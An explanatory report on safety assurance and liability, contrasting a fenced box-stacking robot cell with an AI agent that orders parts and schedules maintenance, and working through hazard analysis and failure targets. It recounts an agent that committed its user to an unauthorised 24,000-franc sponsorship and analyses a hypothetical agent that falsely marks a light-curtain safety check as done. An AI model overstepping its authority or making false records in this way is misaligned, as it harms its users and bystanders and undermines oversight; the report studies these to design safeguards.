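# Safety assurance and liability for single-task automation and for general-purpose AI agents

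## Two kinds of system and the people answerable for them

Safety assurance is the work of finding a system's hazards, reducing them, and producing evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Liability rules determine who pays if the system still harms someone. Engineers, regulators and courts developed both around single-task automation, in which a machine or program does one defined job in a defined place, such as a robot arm that stacks boxes behind a fence. Businesses now also use AI agents, which are language models connected to software tools. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps.

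Before switching on a box-stacking robot, the engineer who sets it up can list every movement the arm should make, but nobody can write such a list for an agent with an e-mail account and a purchasing login. The agent's next step depends on what a supplier replies and how the model responds.

### Two invented examples

Two invented systems, both in the same imaginary factory, serve as running examples.

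System A is a fenced robot cell that stacks boxes on pallets. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the fence's only opening, stops the arm when someone reaches in. The cell runs 6,000 hours a year, a little over two eight-hour shifts every day.

System B is an AI agent that orders spare parts and schedules maintenance for the same plant. It uses e-mail, suppliers' websites and the plant's maintenance database, and it does 50,000 tasks a year, about 137 a day.

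### How a robot cell works

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the parts of an industrial robot in its *Technical Manual*. Sensors detect where the arm is and what is near it. A controller, a computer running a stored program, receives their signals and sends commands to the motors and the gripper. A trained worker usually creates the program by "teaching" the robot, moving the arm through its task with a handheld control at no more than 250 millimetres per second while the controller stores the positions. In System A, a sensor detects a box on the conveyor, the arm goes to the stored pick-up point, the gripper closes, and the arm places the box in the next free position on the pallet.

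The light curtain follows a simpler rule. If something breaks a beam while the cell is running automatically, the arm stops. This is a safety function, meaning one intended to prevent harm, and it works the same way whatever the arm is doing with the boxes.

Fixed logic makes a machine predictable but not necessarily safe. OSHA points out that the arm's movements are predictable only while the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, and that a program can contain movements so rare that workers do not expect them. Studies in Sweden and Japan found that many robot accidents happened outside normal operation, during installation, testing, programming or maintenance. In one case in the manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the arm struck the worker. The sensor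 and the robot both responded as designed, but there was no safeguard for someone servicing the sensor in automatic mode.

### How an AI agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot order a bearing. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, therefore define an agent of this kind as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that runs tools, stores the state of the task and checks results. *Sapien* (2026) describes how the two work in a loop. At each step the harness gives the model the task, the tool calls so far and what each call returned. The model then either names the next tool call or declares the task complete.

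Suppose the maintenance database shows that a conveyor bearing is due for replacement in three weeks. The harness passes that entry to the model, and the model's first output is a request to check the stockroom. The harness runs the query and returns the result, which shows none in stock. The model then requests a search of two supplier sites. One lists the exact part at a high price, and the other lists a cheaper substitute with a different part number. The model's next call e-mails the supplier to ask whether the substitute fits. After the supplier replies, the model places an order and books a technician, and the task ends. No engineer wrote this sequence, and a different reply from the supplier could have led to a different one.

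System A also reacts to its sensors, but an engineer chose each reaction in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference in terms of two kinds of autonomy. The human user keeps "goal autonomy", while the AI has "solution autonomy", the freedom to find and revise the means of reaching the goal.

That freedom can produce results the user never had in mind. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. When the man said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao reads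 this as a split between the "what", which the user controlled, and the "how", which he did not. (Whether such a promise binds the user is a question about legal authority, which has its own rules.)

### The parties

Each system has several organisations behind it and at least one person who may come to harm.

| Position | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the main components | Component maker: supplies the arm, the controller or the light curtain | Developer: trains the language model |
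| Combines the parts into a working system | Integrator: designs the cell, its fence and its program | Integrator: builds the harness and connects the model to the plant's tools |
| Puts the system to use | Employer: the company that runs the plant | Deployer: the same company |
| Runs an outside service that the system relies on | None | Tool supplier: operates the e-mail service, the database software or an ordering site |
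| May suffer the harm | Worker: reaches into the cell or maintains it | Affected outsider: for example, a supplier that makes parts for a mistaken order |

Sources use these labels differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is a party that "develops an AI system and places it on the market" (quoted in *Whose Risks Count?*, 2026) or puts it into service under its own name. That can describe the integrator of System B as well as a developer that sells a finished agent. The Act's "deployer" is the business that uses the system under its authority, and the word has the same meaning here. Reed and colleagues call that business the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in between, which adapt the model to a particular purpose.

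For System A, duties follow the positions fairly closely. OSHA expects the maker to supply safe operating and maintenance information with the robot. The integrator must make sure someone completes a risk assessment before the cell goes into service, and must give the results to the employer. The integrator then tests the cell on site. The employer verifies the tests and must then keep the cell in the condition that passed. An employer that builds its own cell takes on the integrator's duties too. OSHA's manual relies on a 2012 American standard with separate parts for robots and for their integration. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the newer edition adds a third part for companies that use robots, because international standards do not cover users' duties in detail.

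System B has a similar chain on paper, but knowledge is spread along it less conveniently. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle, often smaller and less technically capable, customise the model for the setting where harm occurs. The business at the end knows its own use best but may not know about weaknesses further up the chain. In System B, the developer has probably never heard of the plant's conveyor, and the plant may not know that the model tends to confuse similar part numbers.

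Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, find the same contrast within AI. The developer of a task-specific system, such as one that scores credit applications, often builds it with the customer, so both can foresee most of the harms. The developer of a general-purpose model mostly cannot foresee how customers will use it. They also argue that once another firm retrains such a model or builds it into a larger application, a court cannot cleanly separate the behaviour each firm caused.

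This argument is strongest where the integrator retrains the model. If the integrator of System B only connects tools to the model, without changing it, records can at least show which company supplied which part. Even then, the developer can't foresee every risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that some risks arise only once a model is connected to a particular arrangement of tools, so nobody can fully manage them before integration. Other risks, such as a model's capacity to reproduce sensitive training data, are easier for the developer to reduce once than for every integrator to reduce separately.

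Writers disagree about how much responsibility the deployer should bear. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats tools as independent services and gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated business as the primary responsible party, but they object to making one party responsible for everything, because that party would then answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. Their position fits System B better. The plant chose to use the agent and can limit what it may buy, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model.

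### Assurance, certification and liability

These words are easy to run together, and they do different work.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines an **assured** system as one where there are good reasons to believe that certain harmful behaviours will not occur, or will occur only very rarely, for example no more than once in a million demands. If every task of System B counts as one demand, that limit would allow one such failure in twenty years. A system can go a year without failing and still lack assurance if nobody can justify the claim that failures will stay within the stated limit.

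**Certification** is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, for example, fulfils specified requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as reproduced in Gaia-X's *Certification*, defines it as "third-party attestation". The maker's own statement is called a declaration. Both are part of conformity assessment, which the purchaser or the government can also carry out, according to NIST, the US standards institute. In the European Union, the maker of System A's light curtain would have to complete the legally required conformity assessment before selling it. According to a note in ISO/IEC 17000, reprinted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide a legal guarantee. A worker whom the arm injures may therefore have a claim even if every component was certified.

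**Liability** is the legal responsibility to compensate. It can arise in four basic ways, and the details differ by country. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, published a statement on AI harms in July 2026 that is a convenient guide to liability under English law. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the statement.

*Contract* covers promises the parties made to each other. The plant and the integrator can agree in advance what the system must do, who bears which loss, and up to what amount. Whittaker expects contract to be the main way of dividing losses within an AI supply chain. A contract usually does little for someone who isn't a party to it.

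*Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the other party owed them a duty of care, fell short of the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. An integrator could well be negligent if they mount the light curtain so close to the arm that a hand can reach the arm before it stops. For System B, a plant manager might be negligent if they give the agent an unlimited purchasing account and never look at the orders.

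*Strict product liability* does not depend on carelessness. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* explains that a claimant in the United States generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The test for a defect and whether software counts as a product both matter a great deal for System B.

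*Vicarious liability* makes one person pay for another's wrong because of the relation between them. The usual example is an employer whose employee carelessly causes a collision while driving a company car on company business. The Congressional Research Service notes that the employer ordinarily does not pay for what the employee does outside the scope of the job. English law does not treat an AI agent as a person, even though the agent looks a little like such an employee. Whittaker reports that the taskforce therefore concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, though an employer can be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses it.

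### A difference of degree

Many systems fall between A and B, and legal definitions do not classify them reliably. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, object that the AI Act's definition of an AI system covers any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules. They prefer the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, which depends on whether human knowledge completely defines how the system reaches its outputs.

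Automated vehicles are the best-studied case between System A and System B. A self-driving car has one job but does it on public roads. Nolte and colleagues separate two difficulties that people tend to blame together on AI. The first comes from the open environment, because developers cannot foresee every situation on the road, even if they program the whole car by hand. The second comes from learned components, which engineers cannot readily understand and whose output can change sharply after a slight change in the input. A box-stacking robot with a camera trained to spot damaged boxes has the second difficulty and little of the first. System A has almost none of either. System B has both, and its job also changes from one task to the next. Because a vehicle's job stays fixed, regulators can still test it before use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Reed and colleagues describe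 it, provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle.

Agents also differ from one another. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a five-level scale, from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to a system that runs with no human oversight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the idea of an "action space", meaning everything an agent can reach through its tools and permissions. The plant could shrink System B's action space considerably, for example by removing its e-mail access and limiting its orders to forty listed parts from one supplier. An engineer could then write down nearly everything the agent might do, much as for the robot.

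The underlying model would be the same, however. Wang and colleagues insist that a general-purpose model remains general-purpose even after fine-tuning, or further training, for a single task. The limit on tools probably matters more for the plant, since an agent that can buy only forty cheap parts cannot sign a sponsorship deal. It can still order the wrong one of two similar bearings, and that mistake would be about as hard to predict as before.

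## Defining the permitted use and finding the hazards

How a robot arm can hurt someone depends on its job. An arm that stacks boxes behind a fence endangers only people who reach in or go inside, while an arm that hands parts to a worker is within reach of that worker all day. Engineers therefore define a machine's use before they look for its hazards. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), usually called ISO 12100, sets out five steps for the designer, in order: determine the machine's limits, identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each one, decide which risks need reducing, and reduce them. If too much risk remains, the designer repeats the process.

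### The limits of a machine

The limits cover use, space and time. System A's use might be limited to sealed cartons of up to 15 kilograms, with trained operators outside the fence and only maintenance technicians inside it. The space limits include the reach of the arm and the room a technician needs to change the gripper. The time limits cover wear. If the gripper's suction cups last 1,000 hours, a cell that runs 6,000 hours a year needs six changes in that time, and each change puts someone within reach of the arm.

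The designer must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO defines this as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Axelent, a maker of machine guards, includes a sample assessment of a waste shredder in its guide, and the entry for misuse warns against shredding glass. In System A, an operator in a hurry may reach through the opening to straighten a box without stopping the cell first. The designer has to plan for that even if the manual forbids it. (Whether misuse reduces what the maker must pay is a separate legal question.)

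### Hazards in each phase of a machine's life

According to Kjellén and Albrechtsen, the limits must cover every phase of the machine's life and the people, other machines and surroundings involved. In Axelent's guide, the analyst lists the situations on a timeline from transport to disposal and asks what could hurt someone in each. For System A, the arm could fall from a crane during installation. A technician stands beside the arm during programming, operators clear jams during production, and compressed air may remain in the hoses when someone takes the cell apart.

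US death records give a good idea of which phases matter most. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the description of each case. The search found 41 deaths, 34 of them involving stationary robots. In 32 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit or crushed the worker. At least 24 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions specify the maintenance job in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

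Those are mostly short, unplanned jobs, so workers are tempted to leave the power on. A fence does little to protect workers who have a reason to go inside it. In a fatal accident that US government investigators examined in 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting the robot down, and its arm struck the worker. In another case, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of the robot looking for tools.

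Layne thinks the actual number of deaths is higher, because the search used a limited set of keywords and some descriptions were very brief. The study also lacks figures for hours worked, which are needed to calculate a death rate for maintenance. But more than half of the deaths happened during maintenance, even though a production robot presumably spends far more time running than under repair.

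Nonfatal injuries are more varied. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, examined 1,076 claims. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58 per cent of them, and overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, caused another 21 per cent. Falls, slips and trips made up only 11 per cent of the claims but 30 per cent of the cost. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time. Cutting the power would probably have prevented many of the deaths in Layne's study, but it does not prevent injuries from lifting a heavy gripper or slipping on an oily floor.

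Claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over twenty years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot safety standards may have helped, but they did not test this.

ISO 12100 is under revision. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, lists a draft that was open for comment until 14 September 2026. A draft from ISO has separate headings for people's contact with the machine over its life, the states the machine can be in, and operators' unintended behaviour or misuse. DIN reports that the revision also adds material on cybersecurity and protection against corruption (unwanted changes to software or data). This will matter to any plant where an agent can access a machine's settings or records.

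### Estimating and reducing the risk

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a box jams in System A once every 20 running hours, so someone reaches in 300 times a year, and a blow from the arm could be fatal. The designer does not need a precise probability to see that this risk needs reducing. ISO 12100 also assumes that a hazard will eventually lead to harm if nobody acts on it.

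Changes to the design come first. Better guides on the conveyor might cut the jams from 300 a year to 30, and a longer conveyor would let operators clear the rest from outside the fence. Guards and protective devices, such as the fence and the light curtain, deal with the hazards that the design cannot remove. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe-injury reports to OSHA, calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A light curtain with widely spaced beams might detect a person's body but miss a hand. For maintenance, Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and "lockout", in which the technician locks the power off, typically with a personal padlock, before going in.

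Warnings, manuals and training come last because they work only when someone remembers and follows them, whereas a better-designed conveyor protects even operators who have never read the manual.

ISO 12100 does not cover System B. The standard applies to machinery with at least one moving part, and it counts only physical injury and damage to health as harm. An order for the wrong bearing would not count as harm, and neither would the unwanted sponsorship deal that Yao describes. The plant can still use the standard's method for its agent, but it has to add financial and other losses to the list of harms and find some equivalent of the machine's limits.

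### The operational design domain

The closest equivalent is the operational design domain in automated driving, which describes the conditions under which an automated system is designed to work properly, such as the type of road and the weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city roads or in a storm. Hazard analysts use the domain to identify which road users the car will meet, and engineers use it to determine when the car must stop driving itself.

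"Any task a user may ask" does not work as a domain because it excludes nothing. Suppose the integrator sold System B with that as its stated use. The plant manager might ask it for a bearing, a dismissal letter, or the amount of chlorine to add to the cooling water. A mistake in each would hurt different people in different ways, and the analyst could not tell from the stated use which mistakes to prepare for. Foreseeable misuse also loses its meaning, because it refers to use the designer did not intend, and this stated use covers every request.

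Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, general-purpose models have so many applications that their risks are intractable to evaluate. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no standard assessment exists for a "generic" vehicle.

Khlaaf therefore proposes extending the operational design domain to AI systems in general. The analyst describes each hazard under five headings:

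- the application
- the people involved
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which the harm arises, such as the training data or the user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age or race
- the assets at stake

The analyst must consider every heading, even one that does not look like a source of risk, and must repeat the assessment for each intended use. System B would need one assessment for ordering parts and another for scheduling maintenance. An analyst who looked only at ordering would probably concentrate on money and could overlook the technicians who work inside the robot cell, who would soon come up in an assessment of scheduling.

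The headings are less useful as a boundary for software to enforce. Khlaaf lists 17 areas of application, and one of them, "Manufacturing and Commerce", covers nearly everything the factory does, including System B. A car can measure many of its operating conditions, such as rain or its position on a map, but an agent receives most information about its conditions as text, and a forged invoice may look exactly like a genuine one.

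Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working with smaller domains, which they call "micro-ODDs", as one way to place less trust in AI components. They have in mind mainly safeguards that need AI to perceive their surroundings, as on a self-driving car. The same idea could help with System B. Reordering a listed part from its usual supplier could be one small domain, and choosing a substitute could be another, in which a person approves every order. But if the model decides whether a part counts as a substitute, the plant is relying on the model to identify which orders need approval.

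In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) restrict their method to agents with a specific task, because they find it difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent with a wide scope. Their example is a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send e-mail. These tools set most of the agent's domain. It has no payment tool, so it can't pay anyone itself, whatever a user asks, although it might still e-mail someone who can.

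A first draft of a domain for System B could look like this.

| Condition | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Reorder listed parts; schedule maintenance | Choose substitutes; negotiate contracts |
| Spending | Up to €500 an order and €5,000 a week | Larger orders, which go to a human buyer |
| Instructions | Requests from two named planners | Requests in suppliers' e-mails |
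| Records | Read and update the maintenance database | Personnel and payroll files |
| Period | Until someone changes the model, its instructions or its tools | After a change, until the integrator reviews the hazards |
| Foreseeable misuse | None | A planner splits a €900 order in two to stay under the limit |

Ordinary software outside the model can check the spending limits, but it can't as easily detect whether a sentence in a supplier's e-mail has influenced the model's choice of part. A hazard analysis of System B will show that the row for records permits too much, although it looks harmless.

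### Failure modes and guide words for System A

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards, and each is good at finding different kinds. In failure-mode analysis, the engineer takes each part of the system in turn, asks how it could fail, and works out what would happen next.

System A's light curtain could fail to signal that a hand has broken a beam, and the arm would keep moving. It could also signal a hand that isn't there, which would stop the cell for no reason. That is safe at first, but repeated false alarms may tempt someone to bypass the curtain. A worn brake would let the arm travel further after a stop signal. The gripper could lose suction and drop a box. For each failure, the engineer judges how likely and how serious it is and chooses a remedy, such as a second brake or a sensor that detects the loss of suction.

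This works well for parts that wear out at known rates. It would have missed many of the deaths in Layne's study, because a robot with no broken parts can still kill someone in its cell.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) came from the chemical industry and starts with the intended steps. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "early" and "late" to each one. For System A, the results might include the following.

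| Intended step | Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops when a hand breaks a beam | Late | A worn brake adds 0.1 seconds | A hand moving at 2 metres a second gets 20 centimetres further in |
| The arm lifts one box | More | Two boxes stick together | The second box falls during the move |
| An operator restarts the cell after a repair | Early | The technician is still inside | The arm strikes the technician |
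| A technician cuts the power before cleaning a sensor | No | The technician leaves the cell in automatic mode | The arm restarts during cleaning |

The accident in the last row is much like the one in OSHA's manual. A team using HAZOP can find it because cutting the power is an intended step, even though a person does it rather than a machine, but the team still has to remember to include that step.

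Neither method transfers easily to System B. Khlaaf objects to using failure-mode analysis for AI because it assumes that parts fail randomly and at measured rates. Software failures come from the design and recur under the same conditions. A learned model's failures are even harder to trace to its design, because the design determines how the model learns but not what it learns. An engineer could still use failure-mode analysis for simple breakdowns in System B, such as a database outage, but when the agent orders the wrong bearing, there may be no broken part to find.

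HAZOP has a different problem here. It needs a list of intended steps, and the agent chooses its steps as it goes along.

### Unsafe control actions in System B

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does not need a fixed list of steps. The analyst starts with the losses to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. STPA grew out of work by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who held that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems do not begin with a broken part. They begin with unsafe interactions and poor control among parts that each work as designed, as Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*

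Doshi and colleagues adapt the method to agents. They first list the people the agent affects, including those who never use it, and what each of them values. They then turn each value into a possible loss. In their example, a user of the calendar agent values privacy, so one loss is the release of private information. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its e-mail to a colleague. This happens without an attacker or a faulty tool. They derive a requirement that such e-mails contain only essential details, then turn it into a rule that software can check, which forbids putting private information in an e-mail to anyone not entitled to see it.

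For System B, the analysis could run as follows.

The losses to avoid are injury to operators and technicians, lost production or money for the plant, and unpaid work for suppliers.

A **hazard** is a condition that can lead to one of these losses, such as System A running automatically when nobody has tested its light curtain since the last repair.

A **control structure** maps who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. A planner gives the agent a goal. The agent sends orders to suppliers and assigns jobs to technicians through the maintenance database. The technicians work on the robot cell and report back by e-mail or in the database. The map shows that the agent receives people's reports about the light curtain but no signal from the curtain itself, which is an important gap.

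**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe in four ways.

| Command | Missing when needed | Given when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Ends too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the light-curtain check as done | Technicians repeat finished checks and start to ignore reminders | The agent marks a check as done when nobody did it | The agent marks the check as done before the repair is finished | Not applicable, because this is a single entry |
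| Reserve the cell for maintenance | Production uses the cell on the day of a repair | The agent reserves the wrong cell | The reservation starts after the technician has gone in | The reservation ends while the technician is still inside |
| Order a part | The bearing wears out and the conveyor stops | The agent orders a bearing that does not fit | The part arrives after the repair date | A standing order continues after the machine has gone |

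**Causes and constraints.** The analyst then asks what could lead to each unsafe action and writes a rule to prevent it.

The false entry for the light-curtain check shows how an office task can lead to an injury. Suppose a technician repairs the wiring between the curtain and the arm's controller. To keep the cell running during the repair, the technician adds a temporary wire that bypasses the curtain and forgets to remove it. The curtain's lights look normal, but the arm no longer stops when someone breaks the beams. The plant requires a check after every such repair, in which someone breaks the beams with a test rod and confirms that the arm stops.

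The technician is in a hurry and writes, "Curtain repair finished, test after lunch." A planner has asked the agent to clear overdue jobs, so it closes both the repair and the test, and the reminder disappears from the technician's list. That evening an operator reaches in to straighten a box, and the arm keeps moving.

The agent never sent a command to the robot. Its entry removed the reminder that would have led someone to find the wire.

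A failure-mode analysis of the curtain would not reveal this, because the curtain works. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that such failures often come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. System A's integrator probably drew it at the fence and System B's at the database, so neither would have analysed the path between the two systems. Bloomfield and Rushby add that AI can become more deeply embedded in an organisation than people expect, because of its command of language. They also cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a prescription-drug monitoring system and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

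The analyst can now write the rule that a light-curtain check stays open until the cell's controller has recorded a stop during the test and a named technician has signed for it. The simplest way to apply it is to remove the agent's permission to close safety checks, which means narrowing the draft domain's row for records. Enforcing this limit is part of building the safeguards. The agent can still remind the technician that the check is overdue.

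### Whether the list can be complete

One objection is that nobody can list every hazard of an open-ended system. Nolte and colleagues accept this for automated vehicles, where developers can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it. An agent that exchanges e-mails with strangers is at least as likely to encounter unforeseen hazards.

One reply is that the analyst can limit the actions and the losses without listing every cause. Machine designers have long worked this way. The fence around System A protects people outside it whether a programming error, a faulty sensor or a confused operator set the arm moving. Similarly, the rule for the light-curtain check would prevent a false entry whether the cause was an ambiguous message, a forged e-mail or a model error nobody has yet seen.

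Software can make part of the analysis complete in a stricter sense. Tetteh and colleagues built an STPA tool that uses language models to draft the analysis. For every command, the tool creates four slots, one for each way the command could be unsafe, so nobody has to remember to check them all. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The three commands in the table above give 12 slots, and an agent with 30 commands would have 120.

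The earlier stages have no such protection, because the same tool lets the language model write the losses, hazards and control structure freely. If the model leaves "mark a check as done" off the list of commands, the tool will never create the four slots for that command. Even if every slot in the table is filled, some answers can be wrong.

Doshi and colleagues also tested their rules for the calendar agent. They described the agent's tools and rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private information without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people under the rules. This is strong evidence about the model they wrote, but in a real office the result would also depend on correct labels, since the rules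 would let the agent share a medical appointment labelled "public".

The reply is weakest for commands that can carry almost any content. "Send an e-mail" is one command with four slots, but its "given when unsafe" slot has to cover every harmful thing anyone could write. The agent could promise to pay for a sponsorship, reveal a confidential price, or tell a technician that the robot cell has no power when it does. The last message could kill someone, and the rule about database entries would not stop it.

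Bounding the actions works for System B only to the extent that its commands are narrow, as with a tool that can only reorder listed parts. For e-mail, the integrator could restrict the agent to fixed templates with blanks for the part number and date, or have a person approve each message. If the plant wants the agent to write freely to anyone, the analyst can still describe the possible losses but should not claim to have identified every way the agent could cause them.

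Even a careful analysis needs revising. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery*, a guide to applying ISO 12100, suggests reviewing the assessment when the design is final, when a prototype exists, and again after people have used the machine. Nolte and colleagues want developers of automated vehicles to monitor them on the road and reassess the risk when a design assumption turns out wrong. For System B, a technician's complaint that "the check closed itself" should be enough to reopen the analysis. A new tool should also reopen it, because every command the tool adds needs its own row in the table.

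## Setting a failure target and building the safeguards

The hazard analysis shows that a light curtain must stop System A's arm when someone reaches in. The designer must then decide how often the curtain can be allowed to fail. If people reach into the cell 300 times a year, a curtain that fails every few years would be dangerous. An extremely reliable curtain would waste money if the arm could only bruise them. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that sets these failure targets and makes safety functions work when needed.

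### Choosing the target

European machine builders can choose between two standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. Lundteigen (2026), in *Machine Safety*, explains how both work. Under ISO 13849, the designer answers three questions about each hazard:

- Would the injury normally heal, or could it be permanent or fatal?
- Are people exposed seldom and briefly, or often or for long periods?
- Could someone in danger get out of the way?

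The answers lead to a required performance level (PL), from PL a for the least demanding cases to PL e for the most demanding. Lundteigen's example is a circular saw that must stop when the operator opens its door. The blade can kill, and the operator has to open the door regularly to remove metal shavings. But the operator can see the blade and has room to step back, so the saw needs PL d.

System A also needs PL d, for different reasons. The arm could kill someone and moves too fast to dodge, but people reach in less than once a day and only for a few seconds.

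Under IEC 62061, the designer works out a safety integrity level (SIL) instead. The designer scores the severity of the injury from 1 to 4, then gives points for exposure, the probability of the hazardous event and the chance of avoiding harm. System A might get the top score for severity and 3 points for each of the other three factors, which add up to 9 and require SIL 2. If the designer judged that dodging the arm was impossible rather than rarely possible, that change alone would raise the total to 11 and the requirement to SIL 3, which allows only a tenth as many failures.

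### What the levels mean

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. In System A, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the arm moving when it should stop. A false alarm that stops the cell does not count. The last column below assumes a machine that runs 6,000 hours a year, like System A.

| Performance level (ISO 13849) | Safety integrity level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failures per 100 million hours | Average years between failures |
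|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.7 to 17 |
| b | SIL 1 | 300 to 1,000 | 17 to 56 |
| c | SIL 1 | 100 to 300 | 56 to 167 |
| d | SIL 2 | 10 to 100 | 167 to 1,667 |
| e | SIL 3 | 1 to 10 | 1,667 to 16,667 |
| None | SIL 4 | 0.1 to 1 | 16,667 to 166,667 |

IEC 62061 takes its levels from the general standard, IEC 61508. The band for SIL 4 comes from Lundteigen's course slides on IEC 61508. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives railway signalling as a typical use of SIL 4. IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3. Lundteigen suggests this is probably because people are so closely involved in running machines that human error would make SIL 4 very hard to achieve. According to HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, nobody can claim a rate below one dangerous failure per billion hours, the bottom of the SIL 4 band.

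IEC 61508 also has bands for safeguards that rarely have to act. These bands are based on failures per demand, and SIL 2 covers rates between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000. The hourly bands suit System A better because people reach in nearly every day.

All these figures cover random hardware failures, such as a worn switch. IEC (2022), the body that publishes IEC 61508, distinguishes them from systematic failures, which come from causes such as a wrong specification, a software error or a mistake during maintenance. The forgotten wire that bypassed System A's light curtain is a systematic failure, and it could keep the arm from stopping even if every component met its target.

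Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a switch that wears out, but not for a forgotten wire. The standards therefore regulate how people work, with requirements for specifications, modular software, testing and control of changes. A SIL requires these practices as well as setting a numerical target.

### Redundancy, diagnostics and safe stops

Lundteigen's saw example also shows how a designer reaches a target. A sensor on the door signals that it is open, and a contactor, a heavy-duty switch, cuts power to the motor. In a deliberately extreme version, the operator opens the door once a minute for 16 hours a day. At that rate of use, a contactor fails dangerously about twice per million hours.

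**Diagnostics** are automatic checks that detect a fault before it hurts someone. If they catch 75 per cent of the contactor's dangerous failures and stop the saw each time, the rate of undetected dangerous failures falls to 0.5 per million hours.

**Redundancy** means adding a second part that can do the same job. Lundteigen adds another contactor, so that either one can cut the power. If the two failed independently, both would be out of action only about 0.002 times per million hours. But some causes, such as overheating, can disable both at once. Lundteigen assumes 10 per cent of failures have a common cause, which raises the figure to about 0.052. A third identical contactor would therefore help little. With the door sensor included, the total is 0.13 dangerous failures per million hours, which is within SIL 2.

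One remedy for common-cause failures is to use parts of different designs. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach for the control logic of a paper-cutting guillotine that needs PL e. Redundancy also makes diagnostics more important, because one contactor can fail unnoticed while the other still works.

**Fail-safe stops** make the likely failures end in a safe state. System A's controller could allow the arm to move only while it receives a continuous signal from the light curtain. A cut cable would end the signal and stop the arm. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, describes several standard functions for motor drives. "Safe torque off" removes the motor's driving force, while "safe stop 1" slows the machine in a controlled way before removing that force. "Safely limited speed" is for work that technicians can do only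 with the machine running and its guards disabled. Many of the deaths in Layne's records happened during maintenance, so limiting speed could matter as much as the light curtain.

Cutting the power is not always enough, even for a robot. If System A's gripper loses suction, it drops the box.

### Yearly failures in System A and System B

Suppose System A's complete stop function, from the light curtain to the motor drives, has 3 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. That is within PL d and SIL 2. In a year of 6,000 hours, the expected number is:

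0.0000003 × 6,000 = 0.0018 dangerous failures

This is one such failure in about 556 years for a single cell, or about one a year among 556 similar cells. The figure holds only if someone replaces parts before they wear out, which Lundteigen suggests may be necessary about every ten years.

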